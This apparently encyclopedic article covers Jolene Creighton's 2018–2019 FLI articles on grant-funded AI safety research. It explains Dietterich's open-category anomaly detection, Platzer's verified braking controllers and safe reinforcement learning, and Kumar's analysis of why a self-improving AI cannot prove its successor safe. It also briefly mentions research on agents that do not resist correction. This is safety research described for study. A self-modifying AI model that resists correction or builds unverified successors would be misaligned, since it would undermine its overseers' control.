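# Jolene Creighton's profiles of AI safety researchers funded by the Future of Life Institute

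## The articles, their author and the grants they describe

Between July 2018 and March 2019, the science journalist Jolene Creighton wrote six articles for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. FLI is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology. In 2015 it awarded the first of its AI safety grants, with money from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization. Everyone Creighton profiled either held one of these grants or worked in a programme that grew out of one, so FLI was publishing journalism about work it had funded.

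Creighton co-founded two online popular science publications, From Quarks to Quasars and Futurism, both of which were sold in under four years. In December 2020 Interesting Engineering, a technology news site, announced her as its editor-in-chief. She writes on her website that she still runs From Quarks to Quasars and works as a consultant to science and technology companies. Not all of her writing for FLI was about AI. In October 2018 she covered President Trump's plan to leave a nuclear missile treaty with Russia, in an article that appears in Revathi Kumar's *FLI OCTOBER, 2018 NEWSLETTER* (2018).

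The earliest of the six articles, Creighton's *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018), is an interview with Bart Selman, a computer scientist who studies how quickly machine reasoning could reach and pass the human level. *Governing AI* (2018), published a month later, covers an Oxford programme whose researchers work on the politics of advanced AI rather than its engineering. Creighton next interviewed Thomas Dietterich, who wants AI systems to notice when an object is unfamiliar. *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World* (2018) profiles André Platzer, who looks for mathematical proof that the software in a car or an aircraft controls it safely. The two 2019 articles, *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* and *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, make up one long interview with Ramana Kumar about AI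 systems that redesign themselves.

| Date | Subject of the article | Project that FLI funded (official titles in italics) | Amount recommended, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2018 | Bart Selman, Cornell University | The pace of progress in machine reasoning | — |
| 30 August 2018 | Governance of AI Program, University of Oxford | *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (Nick Bostrom) | $1,500,000 |
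| September 2018 | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State University | *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* | $200,000 |
| 13 December 2018 | André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon University | *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems* | $200,000 |
| 19 and 21 March 2019 | Ramana Kumar, DeepMind | A toy model of agents that reason about changing themselves | $36,750 |

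FLI has a page for each grant, with the amount recommended, a summary and sometimes progress notes. The figures for Dietterich and Platzer come from Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (2016) and *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016). (Revathi Kumar, who is named on FLI's grant pages and several of its newsletters, is not the researcher Ramana Kumar.) The $1.5 million in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* went to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a new research centre, and is not the budget of the programme that Creighton wrote about. The Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom directed with Allan Dafoe, later became the centre's main line of research.

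### Who wrote what

Five of the six articles carry Creighton's byline on FLI's website. The sixth, the Dietterich interview *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World*, appears unsigned on his grant page, which is dated 30 September 2016. The interview must be later than that, because it mentions a paper that Dietterich's team presented at a conference in 2018.

The interview is attributed to Creighton because the Future of Life Institute's *FLI September, 2018 Newsletter* (2018) prints "By Jolene Creighton" after the interview's title. This is good evidence, since the newsletter came from the interview's publisher in the month of publication. The institute's *Archives* date the newsletter to 30 September 2018. The previous newsletter, Revathi Kumar's *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (2018), went out on 11 September with only the governance article in the same slot, so the interview most likely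 appeared between those two dates.

The August newsletter also has the governance article under its original title, which ended with "the Quest to Regulate Artificial Intelligence". FLI later changed the ending to "the Quest to Ensure AI Benefits Humanity" and added a note explaining that the article is not about regulating AI.

Creighton shared the series with other writers. Tucker Davey had already interviewed Brian Ziebart, who works on overconfident image detectors, in March 2018 for *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (2018). In October he spoke to Owain Evans for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018) about how hard it is to learn what people value from behaviour that is often biased.

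### An unsigned article on moral judgment

Creighton may also have written an older piece in the same series, but without a signed original her authorship is unconfirmed. On 6 July 2016 the Future of Life Institute reprinted a Futurism article about Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, and credited it only to "a guest blogger". The reprint is titled *The Evolution of AI: Can Morality be Programmed?* (2016). Creighton had co-founded Futurism, but other people wrote for the site too. A second copy, in Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer* (2016), is also unsigned.

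Conitzer's project, for which FLI recommended $200,000, was about building ethics into AI. His team asked people what they would do in morally difficult situations and used machine learning to look for the general pattern in their answers. If a program could predict such decisions well enough, Conitzer reasoned, it could also make them. He himself raised the main objection, that the same survey a hundred years ago would have produced more racist and sexist answers, and people a century from now may be just as appalled by current ones, for instance on the treatment of animals. A machine that learned from today's answers could get stuck at today's level of moral development. Conitzer also thought that game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, could easily represent pure altruism but had no ready way to express the feeling of owing someone for a past favour.

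His grant page has early results that the article lacks. The team tested recommender algorithms on an existing collection of moral ratings. Online shops use such algorithms to guess a customer's taste from the tastes of similar customers. The best algorithm predicted ratings on a five-point scale correctly 55% of the time. Revathi Kumar compares this with the 20% that random guessing would achieve, which is a low baseline because a program that always chose the most common rating would also beat 20% if the ratings were clustered. She gives no figure for such a program.

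The team also asked people whether a computer or a human should decide in cases such as guiding military drones or assigning donated kidneys. Their answers depended most on how capable they thought computers were of handling complicated tasks, and seemed to depend less on worries about fairness or harm. For familiar jobs, such as setting a car's following distance or calculating an insurance premium, most participants preferred the computer.

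### The 2015 grants

The grants go back to a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and to an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Researchers from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind signed the letter, and Musk, citing their agreement, promised FLI $10 million. FLI put about $6 million of this into an open competition. Individuals and small teams could apply for project grants, and a separate category was for new centres working on policy and forecasting.

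At the end of March the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications for grants totalling about $100 million. Expert reviewers read them, and FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants to send full proposals by 17 May. A review panel decided the final allocations in late June. On 1 July FLI's president, Max Tegmark, announced in *And the winners are…* (2015) that 37 teams, about one applicant in eight, had won a total of about $7 million over three years.

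The extra million came from Open Philanthropy. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) recounts how staff read the first-round applications, concluded that promising proposals would miss out, and added $1,186,000. Together with Musk's full $10 million, this makes up the $11 million in the title of FLI's announcement. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, sat on the review panel. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy counted 11 proposals that he had argued for in the first round, of which ten went forward and four won grants. It also reported that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it added its money. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include any of Creighton's subjects.

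Musk's money had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, which made one- and two-year projects awkward to fund, and Open Philanthropy's staff helped a number of applicants spread their budgets over a longer period. FLI limited overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for running expenses, to 15%. It also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Ramana Kumar received $36,750, but Dietterich and Platzer received $200,000 each. Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have put off some strong applicants, and might partly explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

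Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the $7 million, and the other 36 teams received about $150,000 each on average. Several of those teams wanted AI systems to learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, Benja Fallenstein planned toy models of an agent that would not resist its programmers' attempts to correct it. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions to people. Outside computer science, Peter Asaro studied legal liability for harm caused by autonomous machines, Heather Roff human control over weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford the economic effects of AI. FLI also recommended smaller sums for conferences and education, including $69,000 for Moshe Vardi of Rice University on AI and the future of work.

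The Future of Life Institute held a second round of grants in 2018. The topics it listed included what "general" means when applied to intelligence and how to give research groups reasons to avoid a dangerous race. The institute, which ran on volunteers in 2015, described itself in 2026 as an AI think tank with more than 35 full-time staff. Its newsletters that summer led with global governance, new AI laws and its own AI Safety Index.

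### What readers could learn about the funding

The Selman and governance articles end with a line that describes them as part of an FLI series on the AI safety research grants and names Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project as the donors. The same line appears in the unsigned Dietterich text, Davey's two interviews and the Conitzer reprint. It gives no amount or date, but readers can see from it that the publisher had a stake in the research.

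The copies of the Platzer article and of both Kumar articles now online have no such line and don't otherwise mention a grant. FLI may have left it out from the start or lost it in a later change to the website. The connection is certain, because FLI's 2015 announcement lists both men as recipients. In the second part of Kumar's interview, Creighton quotes him on why a system of proof cannot prove its own consistency. A reader in 2019 would have thought he said this to a journalist, but the sentence came almost word for word from the technical abstract of his 2015 FLI grant, written nearly four years earlier.

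### Theorem provers and classifiers

Platzer and Kumar both rely on theorem provers, programs that help people build mathematical proofs and check every step. The user writes a claim and its assumptions in a formal language. Each further line must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, and the program rejects any line that does not.

Unlike testing, a proof covers every case. Someone who wants to know whether two even numbers always add up to an even number can try a million pairs and still have infinitely many left. The equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) proves it for all whole numbers a and b. Creighton considers such a proof for software the highest safety standard in the field, because it shows that a system gives the correct output for any input. This holds only as far as the researchers gave the prover an accurate description. For example, if their equations for a car's brakes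 assume a dry road, the proof doesn't apply to a wet one.

Dietterich's work starts from the classifier, a program that sorts inputs, often images, into categories. People first label many examples by hand, marking one image as a car and another as a cyclist. Training then adjusts the program until its labels mostly agree with theirs. Given a new image, a typical classifier scores every category on its list and returns the one with the highest score.

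An image detector learns what a cyclist looks like from example pictures rather than a written rule, so its accuracy depends on how closely new pictures resemble those examples. Davey's interview with Ziebart gives the example of a detector that learns from clean, well-lit pictures. It might recognize objects 80% of the time by day but only 40% of the time on a rainy night, with no drop in its confidence. A classifier of this kind can also choose only from the categories it has learned, so if those are cars, cyclists and pedestrians, it will give a kangaroo one of those three labels.

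## Thomas Dietterich: recognizing objects a system was never trained on

The kangaroo is an example of what Dietterich calls the open category problem, in which a classifier trained on a fixed list of categories must notice objects that belong to none of them. His standard example is freshwater insects, which ecologists count to judge how clean a stream is. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes a classifier his team built to count them from photographs. It learned 54 kinds of insect from 100 specimens each and identified about 90% correctly. But the United States alone has about 1,200 species, and nets also bring up leaves and trash. In 2011 the team estimated that an alarm for unfamiliar objects, set so that its two error rates were equal, would miss 20% of those objects and go off for 20% of the familiar insects. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until it could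 handle unfamiliar objects.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Known unknowns are uncertainties that a system's model represents. For example, a diagnostic program may be unable to determine which of its listed diseases a patient has, but it can calculate a probability for each. Unknown unknowns are things the model leaves out. If a disease is missing from the list, the program can't assign it even a low probability.

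Adding more to the model doesn't remove the problem. Nobody can list everything that must be true for a car to start (fuel, a charged battery, no potato in the tailpipe) or every consequence of an action. A more complex model also needs more training data to reach the same accuracy. Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act on an incomplete model of the world.

In Creighton's interview on Revathi Kumar's grant page, Dietterich blames discriminative training, the usual way of building classifiers, which adjusts a program only to tell the listed categories apart. The program converts its raw scores for those categories into probabilities that add up to 100%, so it must assign an unfamiliar object entirely to categories it already has. The conversion also hides weak evidence, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a photograph of a car scores 12 for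 "car" and 11 each for "cyclist" and "pedestrian", while a photograph of a kangaroo scores 2, 1 and 1. The classifier reports a 58% probability of "car" for both.

### What the team had found by 2016

Dietterich's team first tested conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. For an unfamiliar object, it should return an empty set. Kumar reports that the method worked very well when every test object came from a known category, but terribly when the team added new categories. As the training data grew, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) became very confident that the new objects belonged to old categories. The team saw a similar effect in a neural network trained on ordinary photographs and then given character images from the computer game NetHack. More pictures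 of cats and dogs help a program distinguish between the two without giving it any information about other objects.

The team also compared anomaly detectors, programs that score each object by how much it differs from the training data. Isolation Forest did best on the team's rebuilt benchmarks. It repeatedly splits the data at random points until every object is on its own. Unusual objects tend to be separated after few splits, so they get high scores. Methods that draw a boundary around the normal data did worst, and the rest performed about equally well. Most of the detectors needed surprisingly few examples, between 500 and 2,000, but their performance began to decline as the team added more. In 2016 the team was still trying to explain why.

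### Setting the alarm threshold

A detector needs a threshold, the anomaly score above which it raises an alarm. Engineers have no labelled examples of unfamiliar objects on which to try different thresholds and count the misses, because an object that someone has labelled and added to the training data is no longer unfamiliar. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to set the threshold without such examples. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Dietterich was one of the paper's five authors, and it lists FLI among its funders.

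The method has five steps:

1. Collect a clean, labelled set that contains only known categories, and train an anomaly detector on it.
2. Collect an unlabelled mixture from the place where the system will work, such as footage from highways. Nobody has to pick out the unfamiliar objects, but someone must supply *a*, their share of the mixture, or an upper bound on it.
3. Score every object in both sets. For any threshold *t*, let F_known(*t*) be the share of the clean set that scores no higher than *t*, and F_mix(*t*) the same share of the mixture.
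4. Use these to work out F_alien(*t*), the share of unfamiliar objects that score no higher than *t* and would therefore go unnoticed.
5. Choose the highest threshold at which F_alien is still within the acceptable miss rate. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms.

The fourth step is possible because the mixture consists of known and unfamiliar objects in the proportions 1 − *a* and *a*:

F_mix(*t*) = (1 − *a*) F_known(*t*) + *a* F_alien(*t*)

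Rearranging this gives the unknown quantity in terms of things the team can measure:

F_alien(*t*) = [F_mix(*t*) − (1 − *a*) F_known(*t*)] / *a*

In a mixture of 1,000 objects with *a* = 0.1, 900 are familiar and 100 are not. If F_known is 0.90 and F_mix is 0.811 at some threshold, then 811 objects in the mixture fall below it, including 810 familiar ones (90% of 900). The remaining object must be unfamiliar, so F_alien is 1/100, or 0.01, and the alarm catches 99% of the unfamiliar objects. It also goes off for the other 90 familiar objects, a false alarm rate of 10%.

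The calculation is sensitive to small errors, because it divides a small difference by *a*. If chance variation in the sample raised F_mix from 0.811 to 0.815, the estimated miss rate would jump from 1% to 5%. This is why the guarantee needs so much data. If both sets contain *n* objects, the theorem requires

n > ½ ln[2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))] × (1/ε)² × ((2 − *a*)/*a*)²

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails and ε is the allowance for sampling error. To promise 99% detection, ε can be at most 0.01. With *a* at 10% and δ at 5%, each set must then contain about 7.9 million objects. Dietterich's insect collection had 5,400.

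### Guessing too high

Users will rarely know *a* exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if *a* is overestimated, as long as familiar objects generally get lower anomaly scores than the mixture does. An overestimate makes the formula count some familiar objects as unfamiliar. Because these objects have low scores, the estimated miss rate is too high, and the method lowers the threshold to compensate. The lower threshold catches at least as many unfamiliar objects.

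Overestimating the proportion of unfamiliar objects causes more false alarms. Suppose someone enters 0.2 in the example above when the true value is 0.1. The formula then treats 200 objects as unfamiliar, though 100 of them are familiar. To get the apparent miss rate down to 1%, the method can leave only two of the 200 below the threshold, so at least 98% of familiar objects must set off the alarm. If the score distributions were known perfectly, even a guess of 0.11 would push the false alarm rate to 89% or more.

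In the paper's tests, which aimed for 95% detection, the team raised *a* by up to one percentage point. Detection improved by 1 to 5 points, but false alarms rose by 1 to 34 points.

The data alone cannot supply a safe upper bound on *a*. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), a longer study, explains that any value above the true one also fits the two sets of scores. In the extreme, the whole mixture could be unfamiliar objects, many of which happen to resemble familiar ones. Earlier work had proved that no useful upper bound exists without further assumptions about the data. The team compared nine ways of estimating *a* and found several that gave good results with enough data. But an estimate can be too low, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. An expert who knows the setting, such as an entomologist who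 knows how often unlisted species turn up, has to provide the bound.

### How well it worked

In the 2018 experiments, the team aimed to detect 95% of unfamiliar objects. Each object in the artificial data had nine measurements, three or four of which were shifted for unfamiliar objects. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, only 1, 3 and 7 counted as familiar. For Tiny ImageNet, the team trained a neural network on 200 categories of photograph and treated 800 others as unfamiliar.

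| Data | Objects in each set | Unfamiliar share | Unfamiliar objects detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 100 | 1% | 71.0% | 3.3% |
| Artificial | 10,000 | 1% | 91.8% | 5.4% |
| Artificial | 10,000 | 10% | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| MNIST | 11,154 | 10% | 97.1% | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 10% | 90.2% | 62.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 40% | 94.8% | 66.9% |

The method detected too few objects when the mixture contained hardly any unfamiliar ones, such as a single one when 1% of 100 objects were unfamiliar. With more data, it came close to its target using far fewer objects than the theorem requires. In the third row, the formula would have required about 862,000 objects to guarantee the result the method achieved with 10,000.

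The false alarm rate depended mostly on how well the detector could tell the two groups apart. On six standard datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, it ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. When Liu and colleagues reran these tests in 2022 with different sample sizes, the range was 0.06% to 85.05%. The test on photographs is the closest to what a car's camera sees, and it produced false alarms for about two in three familiar objects, too many for a car to pull over each time.

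### What the guarantee covers

Creighton's article calls this the first method to give "a theoretical guarantee of safety for detecting alien objects". In the interview, Dietterich makes the narrower claim that the team can find 99% of new objects "with high probability". His claim is accurate, given a good upper bound on *a* and enough data, but the guarantee covers detection, not safety.

It also assumes that future unfamiliar objects will be of the same kinds as those in the mixture, and in the same proportions to one another. The theorem still holds if their overall share changes, but it doesn't cover a new kind of electric scooter that goes on sale after engineers have collected their highway footage. Liu and colleagues also rule out settings with an adversary, who could choose objects that the detector is likely to miss. Because the 99% is an average over all unfamiliar objects, a system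 could meet it while missing every example of one rare and dangerous kind. Where a single miss would be serious, the paper's only advice is to collect more data or accept more false alarms.

### After the alarm

The theorem also doesn't cover how the machine responds. Dietterich told Creighton that the machine should take a safety action chosen in advance and that, in general, "removing energy from the system is a good idea." For example, when the computers in Google's self-driving car lost power, a backup system slowed the car down and pulled it over.

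He also gave her a case where braking could be the wrong response. If the unidentified object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, a car that brakes hard may slide or be hit from behind. The right action depends on the ice, the cars behind and whether their drivers can stop in time, none of which is included in an anomaly score. Dietterich saw no universal solution, and thought the hard part was to describe correctly how a system should behave and then make sure that it does.

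The team next planned to use the method to control robots and cars. The system would simulate the results of its possible actions. If a simulation led to a state that looked unfamiliar, the system would take safety actions and ask a person for help. In the talk *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2021) presented open category detection alongside newer work on prediction intervals for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the true outcome at a stated rate.

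### Dietterich's later views

The 2024 lecture has bad news for Isolation Forest, at least for images. Dietterich presents a test by Risheek Garrepalli, one of the 2018 authors, with 80 known categories of photograph and 20 new ones. Garrepalli applied Isolation Forest to the internal features that a neural network had learned. Given one new and one familiar image, it scored the new one higher only 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Simply checking whether the network's highest raw score was unusually low worked 72% of the time. (In the earlier example, this check would separate the car's 12 from the kangaroo's 2.)

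Dietterich explains the result with what he calls the familiarity hypothesis. A network learns only the features it needs to separate its training categories, so a new object activates few of them. A network never trained on elephants doesn't detect the trunk and tusks; it only fails to find the parts it knows. To test this, Dietterich and a colleague blurred the objects in photographs and watched which features changed. Most of the highest raw score came from features that respond to familiar parts, as the hypothesis predicts. A detector that works this way doesn't register anything extra, so it would classify an elephant with wings as an elephant. It would also raise a false alarm for an ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree.

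Dietterich places his hope in foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, which may already have the features needed to represent an object they have never seen. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), he credits them with major improvements and calls anomaly detection mature, but also writes that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty". This is compatible with the 2018 theorem, which guarantees detection of a percentage of the kinds of object already present in a sample.

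Theory still lags behind practice in the wider field. Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2026) lists a seminar on out-of-distribution detection, the broader task of noticing inputs that differ from the training data. According to its abstract, most machine learning systems are still built for a world that doesn't change, and the leading detectors are based largely on rules of thumb. The speaker proposes a single mathematical framework that would explain why these detectors work.

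Dietterich now puts more weight on how people respond to an alarm. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) proposes software that would trace an anomaly to the component responsible and suggest a repair, which could range from retraining that component to redesigning the whole system. Dietterich also wants machines to detect near misses, including those that don't break their own safety rules. If a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way and the car passes more than two metres from them, the car has kept its required distance and records no problem. To count this as a near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

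## André Platzer and Ramana Kumar: proving that a system is safe

Dietterich's guarantee is statistical and allows a small share of misses, whereas André Platzer and Ramana Kumar work with mathematical proof, which allows none. Platzer proves facts about a controller whose design he already has. Kumar studied how an AI system could prove facts about its own successor, which doesn't exist yet and may be too capable for the system to predict.

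### A logic for decisions and motion

A car's computer makes decisions at separate moments, while the car moves continuously. Platzer's differential dynamic logic describes both in one formula. As Platzer (2019) explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the user writes a short program that can include differential equations, which describe how quantities change over time.

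For a car approaching an obstacle, the program has two parts. In the control part, the car chooses to brake or, if it passes a test, to accelerate. In the motion part, its position *x* changes at a rate equal to its speed *v*, and *v* changes at a rate equal to the chosen acceleration *a*. This lasts for at most *T* seconds, and then the computer decides again. The safety claim has the form

Init → [(Control; Motion)\*] Safe

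The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". If Init is true at the start, then Safe is true however long the car drives and whichever allowed actions it takes. The program specifies only when the car is allowed to accelerate, so one proof covers every controller that stays within those limits, however cautious or aggressive.

### The braking car

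Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the test for a train that must stop before a certain point, and it works equally well for a car. Let *A* be the car's acceleration, *B* its braking rate and *d* the distance to the obstacle. The car may accelerate only if

*vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *d*

The first two terms are the distance the car covers while accelerating, since the computer may not decide again for *T* seconds. The third is the distance it then needs to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 5 m/s², and its computer decides every half second. Before the next decision, it would cover 5 + 0.25 = 5.25 metres and reach 11 m/s. Stopping from 11 m/s takes 121/10 = 12.1 metres. Accelerating is safe only if the obstacle is at least 17.35 metres away.

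The proof depends on a simpler condition, *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *d*, which means that the car could still stop in time if it braked now. The user assumes that this is true at the start and shows that each round of the program keeps it true, so the proof covers a drive of any length. If the car brakes, its stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the obstacle, so the condition stays true. If the car accelerates, the program has already checked that enough room will be left. As long as the condition is true, *d* can't be negative, so the car has not passed the obstacle.

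At 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, the car may brake but not accelerate. If the obstacle is 9 metres away, the starting assumption is false, so the proof does not apply.

### What such a proof shows

The proof above establishes only one stated property, that the car never passes the obstacle, and a car that never moves also has this property. Creighton describes a stronger guarantee in both the Platzer article and the second Kumar article: that a system gives the correct output for any input.

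It also holds only within the model, like the earlier example that assumed a dry road. If rain reduces the braking rate from 5 to 3 m/s², stopping from 11 m/s takes 20.2 metres, and a car that accelerated when it was 17.35 metres from the obstacle will hit it. The theorem is still true, but it describes a car that brakes at 5 m/s². Platzer acknowledges this limit in his overview, where he proves a theorem about a bouncing ball and remarks that renaming the file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" wouldn't make any actual car safer. The theorem doesn't fit real balls either, because it assumes they lose no speed when they bounce.

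### Why a small core matters

Platzer's team carries out these proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that replaced an earlier one called KeYmaera. In the old program, a mistake in any of about 66,000 lines of code could have made it accept a false theorem. The new program is about as large, but only a core of under 2,000 lines, which holds the axioms of the logic and a mechanism for applying them, can accept a step in a proof. People can check 2,000 lines far more thoroughly than 66,000. The rest of the code searches for proofs, and a mistake there may make the search fail but can't make the core accept a false step. Platzer told Creighton that his team can automate the search much more boldly because the core also works as a safety net.

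Users still have to trust more than the core of KeYmaera X, because it uses outside programs, Mathematica or Z3, for questions about the arithmetic of real numbers. KeYmaera X can check some of their answers independently, but in practice only for problems of medium complexity.

On her page about the grant, Revathi Kumar credits FLI's money with major contributions to KeYmaera X, including the first public release of its source code and a library of reusable proof steps. The project was meant to make verification faster. Platzer's group had already put considerable effort into analysing ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid a collision. Writing all of its decision tables into the logic would have produced about half a trillion cases, so the researchers instead proved which advice is safe in which situations and compared the tables with the result. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a set of slides,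 Platzer shows an encounter in which ACAS X tells the pilot not to climb and the planes collide, although they would have missed each other if the pilot had changed nothing.

### Limiting what a learning agent can do

Size is also a problem for programs that learn. Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that including a whole neural network in the formal model usually makes it infeasible to prove safety over unlimited time. In 2018 Nathan Fulton and Platzer published a method that restricts a reinforcement learning program's choices instead of proving the program itself safe. Before each action, a monitor derived from the proof removes any choice that fails the proved test. In the braking example, the learner has to brake when the obstacle is 15 metres away. At 40 metres it can choose either action, and can learn which is better for speed, comfort or fuel. If the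 equations are accurate, the car is safe during and after training.

A second monitor compares the car's measured motion with the model's equations. If the two disagree, the model is wrong and the actions it permits may be dangerous. The 2018 method then lets the learner try other actions and rewards it for returning to conditions that the model describes. The method offers no formal guarantee while the model is wrong.

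Platzer told Creighton that his next step would be to give a system several possible models and let it switch between them. Fulton and Platzer do this in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a set of models, each with its own safety proof. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every model in the set, and the program discards any model that an observation contradicts. Suppose a car's brakes might slow it at either 5 or 3 m/s². At 3 m/s², the car needs 25.4 metres to accelerate safely, so it must use that limit at first. If it brakes once and slows at 5 m/s², it can discard the 3 m/s² model and use the 17.35-metre limit. One version of the program chooses safe actions specifically to distinguish between the models.

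Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for this work.

The proof requires that one of the models in the set is accurate. Dietterich would recognize this weakness, because a list of models can be incomplete just as a list of categories can. If the road is icy and no model on the list includes ice, the program may discard all of them. The basic algorithm allows an action when every remaining model permits it, so with no models left, it allows every action.

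Feng and colleagues, who include Platzer, replace the list with a range. Their program starts with cautious bounds on an unknown quantity, such as how strongly a train responds to its brakes, and narrows them as measurements come in, so the train can run closer to its true limits. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

### Language models that write the proofs

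The small core has become more useful now that language models can write proofs, because it rejects any faulty step. A model's many mistakes therefore waste only time and money. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, again including Platzer, had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose proofs for KeYmaera X to check. When a proof failed, the language model summarized what had gone wrong and tried again. The researchers designed five hard problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of them, but the new system proved all five, each within eight runs and $24 of model use. A human expert had needed three days for the power plant alone. When the researchers gave the model the full record of its attempts instead of summaries, it solved only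 two.

Matching the model to a real system remains laborious. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines the part of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, that steers a car along a planned path. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that a simplified vehicle stays close to its path. He did not prove anything directly about Autoware's code, but ran it in simulators and checked how far the recorded behaviour met the proof's assumptions. The simulated cars reached their target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres, and their target speeds to within 0.8 m/s.

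### Systems that redesign themselves

In all of this work, people write down the models and limits before the system runs, whereas Kumar was interested in systems that people can't describe in advance. His interview with Creighton is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and so gets better at making further improvements. He does not count ordinary training, which makes a system better at its task without changing its basic design. Kumar thought recursive self-improvement could plausibly lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a broad range of problems, including ones its designers did not plan for. For that to happen, highly competent agents must be possible, and a series of small improvements must be able to produce them. He also named other routes to AGI, such as faster hardware or a sped-up copy of a human brain, but pointed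 out that an AGI built in any of these ways could then redesign itself.

Creighton wrote in 2019 that AI systems needed people to supply new code and training algorithms. By 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code at leading AI companies and doing a growing share of the research there, without the kind of proofs Kumar had in mind.

Kumar rejected two simple safeguards: forbidding self-improvement, and allowing only harmless changes, such as more memory. He expected that telling harmless changes from harmful ones would require nearly as much understanding as solving the whole problem. He wanted the existing system, the "parent", to judge the safety of a "child" too capable for people to assess.

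### Why the parent cannot approve the child

Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, present the difficulty as an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The parent takes an action only after proving that it is safe. Building a child is such an action.
2. The child will follow the same rule.
3. The child is more capable, so the parent can't work out in advance what it will do. The parent can reason only from the rule.
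4. The parent must therefore prove that whatever the child proves safe really is safe.
5. If both use the same proof system, that system must prove this about its own proofs.

The last step is impossible for any consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The parent could take that step for an action it had proved safe, but it needs to take it for actions it can't foresee.

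Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that the system never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. So a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The parent can't ignore consistency, because anything follows from a contradiction. According to the abstract on Kumar's grant page, Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016), an inconsistent system could prove any action "safe".

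Creighton concludes from this that an AI system cannot use its own reasoning to determine whether its reasoning is good, which is a stronger claim than Gödel's theorem supports. The theorem only rules out a system formally proving its own consistency. An AI system could still check individual proofs for errors, compare its predictions with what happens, or prove that a weaker system is consistent. It could also have good evidence, short of proof, that it is reliable, as people do. Kumar is more careful in the interview, saying that the theorem makes it "difficult" for agents to show that their successors' proofs can be relied on.

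### Weaker successors and model polymorphism

One way around this, which Kumar and Fallenstein call descending trust, is to give the child a weaker proof system. A parent that uses a system T100 can prove that the conclusions of a weaker system, T99, are true, so it can build a child that uses T99. That child can build one that uses T98, and so on. Each generation is supposed to be more capable than the last, yet it has to use a weaker proof system. After a hundred generations, the descendant uses T0 and can't approve any successor.

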